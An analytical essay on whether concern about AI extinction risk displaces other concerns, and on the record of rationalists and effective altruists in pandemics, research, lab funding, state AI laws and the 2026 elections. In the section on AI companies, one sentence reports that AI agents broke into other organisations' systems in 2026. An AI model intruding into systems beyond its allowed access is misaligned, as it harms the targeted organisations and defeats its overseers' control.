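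Results from other countries are mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research showing that concern about the climate fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. One study of several countries found that attention to climate change fell but worry did not necessarily, and proposed a finite pool of attention rather than a finite pool of worry.

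Willingness to make sacrifices for a cause may be easier to displace than worry about it. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice* reports on a survey in Austria in May 2020 that asked people whether they would make sacrifices for the environment. Worry about the economic effects of Covid-19 influenced their answers more than worry about catching it. The least willing were people who were either very worried about the economy or not worried at all. Values and attitudes to the environment had a larger effect than either worry.

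### Experiments with news about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments to see whether news about extinction from AI makes people care less about its present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

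Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years and how significant they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings.

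| Rating | Scale | Effect in the first or second experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, some effects will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, only three effects in the table were statistically significant: the two on existential harm and the rise of 0.18 for immediate harm. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, just missed the usual threshold and did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

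Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people dismiss AI's present harms. But they didn't test the effect of years of reading about extinction, and participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them.

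Above all, the experiments compare AI harms with one another, not with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Hoes and Gilardi say they measured how important people considered other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the result. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures people's concern about those other threats after showing them warnings about AI.

The closest experiments test whether other crises displace concern about the climate. In one experiment that Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe, Europeans who read a message mentioning Covid-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate. In another experiment, in Germany, the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action. A warning about AI could reduce concern about other problems or leave it unchanged.

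In the 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for other threats. This fits Alexander's idea that concerns are complements better than the idea that people have a finite pool of concern, though general pessimism could also explain it.

The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* calls Hoes and Gilardi's results "rather definitive". It quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said he had been wrong to call existential risk a distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Narayanan noted that the experiments tested for distraction in individual opinion, not in the coalitions that influence policy. He saw no sign of it in those coalitions either, since campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work.

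The replies were more cautious. One reader pointed out that nobody had tested whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction. Another thought the results might hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, because committed people on each side often dismissed the other. That reader cited Yudkowsky, who has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Committed people matter most in a dispute about the rationalist community.

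### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

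Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven broad ranges.

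People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. If long-standing rationalists resemble these experts, another talk about AI would change their views little.

The share who agreed that the world should give priority to reducing the danger of extinction from AI, along with other large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Respondents could agree without giving the other risks lower priority, and nobody asked them whether those risks had become less important to them.

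The study also had no control group, such as an audience that heard a talk on another subject or answered the questions twice without a talk, so it can't show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper and were the two people on stage, acknowledge that respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and that people who choose to attend such a talk differ from the public. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

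### Attention and funding after the warnings of 2023

In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, many AI scientists and executives signed public warnings about the risk of extinction from AI. Critics replied that these warnings would divert resources and legislation from AI's present harms. They included Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini, who campaign against those harms, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Later that year, a contributor to the EA Forum complained that neither side had offered much evidence and looked for data on whether the warnings had this effect.

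In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI safety summit the next month focused more on extreme dangers, with three of its four discussions of risk concerning subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

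Data on Google searches and Twitter followers gave little sign that concern about existential risk distracts from other concerns. The contributor estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches about 14 other subjects and people, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though searches about existential risk seemed to reduce interest in copyright and increase interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. Several critics of AI gained Twitter followers faster during the period of alarm than before it. The contributor admitted that the model of searches probably left out important influences, which is a serious weakness when most of the estimated effects are small.

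Funding for work on AI's present harms also held up. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33m over three years, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200m for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, though, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings.

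The contributor works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, but reported evidence on both sides and claimed only that it provided "some reason" to doubt that worrying about extinction distracts from other concerns. The contributor also came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed about the size of each danger would have little left to argue about, and counting tweets would not resolve a disagreement about size.

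That is true of a dispute over which problem deserves priority, but the effect on other problems still matters to anyone who thinks several are serious. The contributor did not look for an effect on nuclear policy, pandemic preparedness or climate spending, the outcomes that would test the claim made by Richards and his co-authors.

The alarm may also have been too brief to displace many other concerns. According to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), public talk of extinction had largely faded as people began to use AI at work and at home. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Both judgements predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a longer period of alarm.

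### From the public to a small community

Researchers have tested whether fear of extinction from AI reduces concern about AI's other harms, and whether Covid-19, war and recession reduce concern about the climate. People's existing worries have usually persisted, though their attention shifts more easily, at least for a few months. Few studies have tested whether worry about AI draws concern or attention away from known threats, either among the public or among rationalists.

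Even if the results on worry applied perfectly to rationalists, they would be weak evidence about rationalists' careers. Suppose that concern about AI attracts 200 newcomers to a community, ten of whom later work on pandemics or nuclear war, but that it also persuades 15 members who would have worked on those threats to work on AI instead. Those threats lose five workers overall. But the 15 may fear nuclear war as much as they ever did, in which case a survey of their worries would find no crowding out.

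The result depends on how many people concern about AI brings in and what they would otherwise have done. If 20 of the newcomers had moved to working on the known threats, those threats would have gained five workers. Concern about AI could therefore help other causes by enlarging the community, even as it takes a growing share of members' time. This is most plausible when the newcomers would otherwise have had ordinary software jobs. It is least plausible for a fund like the one Alexander described, which has a limited budget and would probably have spent it on another existential risk.

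Researchers could measure displacement directly. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many of those accepted and those turned away were working on nuclear war, pandemics or climate change five years later. Funders could publish which grants they would have made next if they had spent less on AI. Either would be better evidence about crowding out in a small community than another survey of public fears.

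## Case studies: rationalists and their allies in public affairs

Rationalists, effective altruists and their allies have worked on pandemics, a known threat, as well as on AI, so some of the claims about their abilities can be checked against what happened. Since 2020 they have warned of a pandemic, run for Congress, abandoned a research programme, written laws and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections.

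### Who noticed Covid-19, and when

Rationalists sometimes cite Covid-19 as evidence that they see danger sooner than other people. On 27 February 2020 the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, which compared the calm of the previous weeks to people's behaviour in a 1960s experiment. People alone in a room that filled with smoke soon left, but most stayed if the others present seemed unconcerned. LessWrong republished the post the next day.

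An effective altruist had raised the alarm a month earlier. *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, an EA Forum post from late January, estimated a more than 2% chance that the virus would kill over 50 million people within a year. It also correctly predicted a vaccine in about a year. Some readers were sceptical. One offered to bet $100 at even odds that confirmed deaths in 2020 would not exceed 10,000, but by early February he thought he would probably lose.

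In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, a critic on the same forum calls the community's good record a myth. In a poll of 24–26 January, 37% of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. On 2 February the *New York Times* reported that experts thought a pandemic increasingly likely. Serious worry did not appear in LessWrong posts until the second half of the month, and the forum's most prominent warning came three days after the CDC, the American public health agency, told people to prepare for severe disruption. A LessWrong member who reviewed the newspaper's February coverage also found that Falkovich's post roughly matched it, although a reader of the newspaper had to pick out a few important articles from more than 300.

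Posts may not record everything members did. One commenter had heard that some rationalists expected a lockdown and worked out whom they wanted to spend it with, perhaps without mentioning it on LessWrong. Another remembered telling their parents to wear masks at the airport, based on rationalist sources, when the American government did not recommend it. The critic argued that a fair test would compare LessWrong's readers with similar people who had never read the site, such as computer science students. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, so the early warnings don't show that rationalist training helped.

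Scott Alexander gave himself a B-minus. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), he thought the people who did well had acted sensibly on a modest probability of a pandemic, rather than predicting one. On 20 February, even superforecasters had put the chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later at 3%, and the total did pass 200,000. In his view, a 10% chance of a disastrous pandemic is enough to justify buying some extra food and cancelling large gatherings.

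Alexander had noticed the same thing when he surveyed a forum on probabilistic reasoning about cryonics, the freezing of brains in the hope of reviving them later. Frequent users gave it a 12% chance of working and people with no interest in it gave 15%, but many of the frequent users had paid for it. The community may have a similar attitude to AI, but people who act on small chances of disaster will also raise false alarms. Alexander praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for her early warnings about Covid-19, but she had given similar warnings about Ebola in 2014, quoting a forecast of a million cases when there turned out to be about 30,000. A false alarm matters more when people have devoted their careers to preventing the disaster than when they have only stocked up on tinned food.

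### What specialists thought of the amateurs

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, belonged to the effective altruism movement and was angry with it. In an April 2020 podcast interview, which the critic of LessWrong quotes at length, he agreed that many effective altruists had noticed the danger before most non-experts. But he said they had worked out for themselves things that were in most epidemiology textbooks, and had attacked with far too much confidence a British government whose scientific advisers were weeks ahead of them. People who knew the subject found the discussion so irritating that they wanted to leave.

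Lewis was also wary of cloth masks, because in one trial health workers who wore them did worse than the control group. In *How we failed*, Kulveit and Leech, two effective altruists who worked on the pandemic, count masks among the subjects the community got right early. But they share some of Lewis's criticisms of the community's other habits. They say members stayed too cautious through 2021 and were slow to return even to outdoor activities after vaccination. They also say some members ignored good research summaries because they distrusted the policies of the agency that produced them.

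Together, these accounts suggest that clever outsiders could make useful judgements about their own safety within weeks, but were less reliable when they advised governments. Rationalists who move from AI to nuclear strategy or climate policy could have the same weakness.

### Whether it changed anything beyond members' own conduct

In March 2021 Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's former chief adviser, gave two bloggers some of the credit for changing the government's policy. Falkovich and Speyer's *Monastery and Throne* reproduces his message, in which he thanked Falkovich and said that Falkovich's post and one by "ScottA" had helped people in Downing Street "realize we were going terribly wrong". Alexander opened the second post, *Coronavirus* (2020), by calling its claims very weak and asking readers not to let it overrule government advice.

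The dates allow other explanations. The posts appeared on 27 February and 2 March, but the government's action plan of 3 March still aimed to limit the social and economic impact. Policy began to shift around 12 March, when expert advisers warned of 500,000 deaths if the virus spread unchecked. Two days later the BBC reported that 229 scientists had signed a letter calling for tougher measures. The lockdown came on 23 March. The posts may have made Cummings more willing to listen to the experts, but they cannot have been enough on their own. He later told MPs that Britain had failed to "see the smoke" in January, according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament, so he at least remembered Falkovich's image.

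Falkovich was unsure how much credit he deserved. In *Changing British Minds* (2021), he wrote that a year later he still didn't know whether the March lockdown had been right. He had also wasted time studying hydroxychloroquine, which proved mostly useless against Covid, and had underestimated vaccines in a later forecast. He concluded that being correct and getting people to act together are different skills. He compared rationalists to monks whose observations usually reach rulers only after other people have made them more respectable. Cummings, however, happened to read rationalist writing directly.

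Jan Kulveit, an effective altruist and AI alignment researcher, left alignment work for a year to start an epidemic forecasting project with colleagues at Oxford and friends from the Czech effective altruism group. *What we tried*, which he signed "Jan K", describes how the team combined the judgements of skilled forecasters with epidemic models. The team published estimates for most countries of how the outbreak might develop under weak and strong restrictions. It also studied which restrictions worked and published the results in *Science*. It advised state-level governments in Pakistan and helped a vaccine manufacturer predict where infections would be common enough for a quick trial. These predictions made little difference, because infections were common almost everywhere.

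Kulveit also helped create and run a scientific advisory group for the Czech government from March to June 2021. A reader pointed out that the country had done well in the first wave but later had one of the highest recorded death rates in the world. Kulveit replied that he had little influence on the first wave, that the country changed its health minister four times, and that better record-keeping made it look worse than its neighbours. These explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to tell how much good the advice did. Kulveit estimated that this work made up between a large portion and a majority of effective altruists' impact on the pandemic, but he is also the person with the greatest stake in that estimate.

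The project is nevertheless good evidence that people from AI safety can do useful technical work on a known threat at short notice. The obstacles were mostly institutional. Oxford could not accept one large donor's money on terms that let the team hire forecasters in time, and no effective altruist funder provided the $100,000 to $500,000 that Kulveit thought the project needed in June 2020. Kulveit and Leech think the community failed to influence policy in the United States, where it was largest, even though its biggest funder already supported a leading centre for health security. They think Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer from outside the community, had more success with a mask campaign that spread the idea that people could make masks at home.

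### Carrick Flynn's campaign

In 2022 effective altruists tried to get one of their own elected to Congress. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and Georgetown, sought the Democratic nomination in a new Oregon district and made pandemic preparedness his main cause. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor, funded a political committee that spent more than $10m supporting Flynn, an enormous sum for a House primary. A committee close to the Democratic leadership added about $1m. Flynn came second, with roughly half as many votes as Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

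The money may have hurt Flynn. Several rivals jointly protested the party committee's involvement, and reporters kept asking why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about one seat in Oregon. Flynn had spent years away from the state and had never held office, while Salinas had the support of unions and local politicians. Newcomers usually lose to candidates like her, so his defeat does not show that voters rejected pandemic preparedness.

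Bankman-Fried's committee did better with candidates who already had a political base. It also supported Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina state senator, who won her primary that year and went on to Congress. The committee lost its funding when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Flynn's campaign directed effective altruists' money and effort towards pandemics, a known threat, instead of AI, as critics of the AI agenda recommend. It still depended on local trust and political experience, which effective altruists could not quickly buy.

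### MIRI gives up on its own research

MIRI's record is relevant to the opposite claim, that rationalists are especially suited to alignment research. From about 2014 the institute worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoning, including how a perfect decision-maker should treat unproven mathematical claims or trust a future version of itself. Its best-known result, from 2016, is *logical induction*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking a limited amount. Other theorists took the result seriously, but it has not given anyone a way to control a modern AI system.

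MIRI then began a second line of research and kept most of it secret. At the end of 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that alignment research in general was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made policy and public communication its top priorities. It now wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

MIRI's negative verdict on its own programme counts against the idea that clear thinking about rationality leads to technical success, but MIRI is one small organisation and the programme was unusually ambitious. The problem may be too hard for anybody, as MIRI believes, or MIRI may have chosen the wrong approach.

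Paul Christiano, another member of the wider community, had more practical success. He had long written about alignment on LessWrong, and he helped develop the technique of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Companies adopted it widely because it makes chatbots better at following instructions. Critics inside AI safety object that it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that the commercial benefit would have come soon anyway.

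MIRI's public campaign has reached people its research never did. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026 and that Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March. The protest drew between a few dozen people and a couple of hundred. MIRI has shown that researchers can learn to attract attention, but not yet that they can turn it into policy. No government has agreed to the halt that the book calls for.

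### Whether the community helped start the AI companies

The most damaging charge against the community is that its ideas and money helped create the companies it now fears. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought rationalist worries to a large audience and, as Transformer notes, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

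Donors allied with the rationalists also funded AI labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30m, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds MIRI, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried's company put in about $500m the next year. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to one in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

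One reply is that somebody would have built these systems anyway. Google already employed many of the best researchers, and OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1bn before Open Philanthropy gave anything. This is a good defence of the 2017 grant, which was small beside what Microsoft later invested. It is a weaker defence of the ideas, because the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing AGI when few other investors or researchers took it seriously. Speeding up development by even a few years would matter if alignment needs time.

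Another reply is that worried people inside a company can make it safer. A test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The board had the formal power to remove him but not enough support among employees and investors to keep him out. Anthropic is a stronger example for the defenders because it pays for a good deal of safety research. But it also competes to build powerful models, and its agents were among those that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

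A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay about political strategy, blames the community's politics for leading people who cared about safety to join AI companies. He argues that they lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives and would have done more good by opposing the companies from outside. The essayist replied that most staff at these companies are ordinary, mostly apolitical technical people. That weakens the claim that the community supplied the workforce, but it does not settle how much the community's ideas influenced the founders.

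The history partly contradicts both sides of the dispute over rationalists' ability to influence people. Rationalists persuaded some very capable engineers and investors that AGI mattered, but they were much less successful at persuading them not to race to build it.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to regulate the most powerful AI models because of catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced it in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation partly funded by effective altruist donors, co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or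 $500m in damage.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did some prominent Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Supporters suspected that industry pressure mattered more. Both may have influenced him, and it is impossible to tell from the veto message how much each did.

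Exactly a year later Newsom signed a weaker bill from Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a similar bill, which Alex Bores had sponsored in the state assembly, after she negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

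Advocates of AI safety can claim two laws within about two years of their first major bill. They relied on experienced legislators for much of this, which fits the view that technical people should supply proposals and leave the politics to specialists. But the laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and a company can comply while still racing its competitors.

### The 2026 elections

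The AI industry had begun to organise before either governor signed these laws. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with money from investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of the network's first advertisements attacked Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Gold also described the opposing group, Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart.

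Public First's founders were politicians rather than rationalists. Its political organisation had raised $80m, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The group can be seen as an attempt to buy the political skill that rationalists lack. Anthropic's funding also gives opponents reason to ask whether the company wants rules that would burden its competitors.

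Bores lost his primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First had spent $15m to help him and Leading the Future $8m to defeat him. As in Flynn's Oregon race four years earlier, the side that spent more lost, even though Bores, unlike Flynn, had held office. But the defeat angered many OpenAI employees, and after they protested, Brockman abandoned a plan to give Leading the Future another $25m.

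The table shows NDTV Profit's figures for the whole campaign, published before officials had settled two of Leading the Future's races.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63m | At least $54m |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future won more often partly because it chose safer candidates. It lost most of its riskier bets, including more than $4m spent supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarizes *WIRED*'s reporting. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, which is not impressive on its face either, since a group backing 17 candidates with even chances would do at least that well about 31% of the time. But the ten included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law. That law, as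 passed in 2024, mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, so some of the winners are interested in issues far from extinction risk. Foushee, whom Public First also supported, narrowly survived her primary and promised to regulate chatbots.

Much of the result had nothing to do with either group. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe a national swing to the Democrats, who campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. Public First did better with its Democrats than with its Republicans, several of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The two largest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to a count from The Intercept that HR NEWS (2026) cited a few days before the vote in *AI Money Went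 Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The November results are therefore weak evidence about whether their advertising works.

The election results are an even weaker guide to future law. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. A candidate who takes money from an AI safety group could disappoint it in the same way. A federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Spokesmen for both sides claimed success after the election, but the new members had not yet voted on anything.

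### A single cause or a broad movement

These campaigns have sharpened a disagreement about whom AI safety should work with. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and who posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Listeners would doubt that she believed in the asteroid, and those who disliked her views on zoning would have a reason to ignore her. The essay accepts that AI safety needs politics, because its advocates seek laws and treaties. But it argues that organisations should avoid other issues, that prominent advocates should keep their opinions on those issues to themselves, and that the movement should seek champions in both parties.

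The essay's main evidence is climate change, which began with an appeal to everybody and became a left-wing cause in the United States. The essay attributes this partly to fossil fuel companies and partly to activists who took positions on too many other subjects. One reader objected that this is too simple, since supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly divided on climate action. Opposition from a rich industry might also have split the parties even if activists had kept to climate. AI safety now faces such opposition too, and its advocates won't end it by staying silent on other subjects such as housing policy.

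Transformer argues for a broad movement because only a small crowd will protest about superintelligence, while many people worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. Alex McCoy, who organises for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Congress will act on AI whatever happens and will listen to whoever turns up. He expects it to leave out AI safety advocates' concerns if they refuse to join other groups.

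Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would drop existential risk to keep its members happy. He thinks AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Violence is another danger. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI. The group whose online forum he had used condemned the attack. Transformer answers that decades of climate activism have produced little violence against oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence.

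Both sides can cite the elections. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, so campaigners have a large constituency. But a local ban may only move a data centre to another town, and it doesn't make the AI system inside safer. Leicht's worry is reasonable if campaigners use their influence to win local bans, but less so if they trade support with unions or parents' groups to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as incident reporting and outside testing.

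Separating individuals from coalitions resolves some of the disagreement. An alignment researcher can stay silent about immigration while her organisation signs a joint letter with a trade union. Choosing between the parties is harder. One commenter on the essay wanted AI safety to join the left, which already opposes AI. The author answered that much of the left considers AI a scam and so rejects the premise that it could soon be powerful. He also thought Republicans with doubts about AI, such as Senator Josh Hawley, were worth courting because their party would hold the presidency until at least 2028. That reason still held after the Democratic gains in November.

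LessWrong's members can still talk about subjects other than AI. The essay's rule is strictest for people who speak for AI safety in public, and a forum post about pandemics is unlikely to lose anyone a vote in the Senate. But the rule does conflict with Yudkowsky's hope in 2009 that one community could produce clear thinkers for many causes, because a spokesman known for a single cause cannot easily use his reputation to help other causes.

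### The limits of a few cases

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened. An official who quietly used a rationalist's advice, or a biologist who left for alignment research and achieved nothing, would not appear here. Cummings publicly acknowledged the influence of Falkovich's post a year after the event. Without that message, the post might look like a blogger's failed attempt to influence anybody. Other posts may have had as much effect without anyone saying so publicly.

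The participants also differ too much to be treated as one group. Falkovich is a rationalist, Flynn is an effective altruist, and Carson is a former congressman whose group, Public First, took money from an AI company. Public First's results provide evidence about what allies can do with money, but almost none about whether programmers on LessWrong would make good politicians.

Above all, nobody knows how other people would have done in the same position. First-time candidates often lose, governors veto popular bills, and most research programmes on very hard problems fail. To show that technical people are unusually bad at politics, critics would need to compare them with lawyers or economists who attempted equally difficult things, and defenders would need a similar comparison to show that rationalists are unusually good at alignment.
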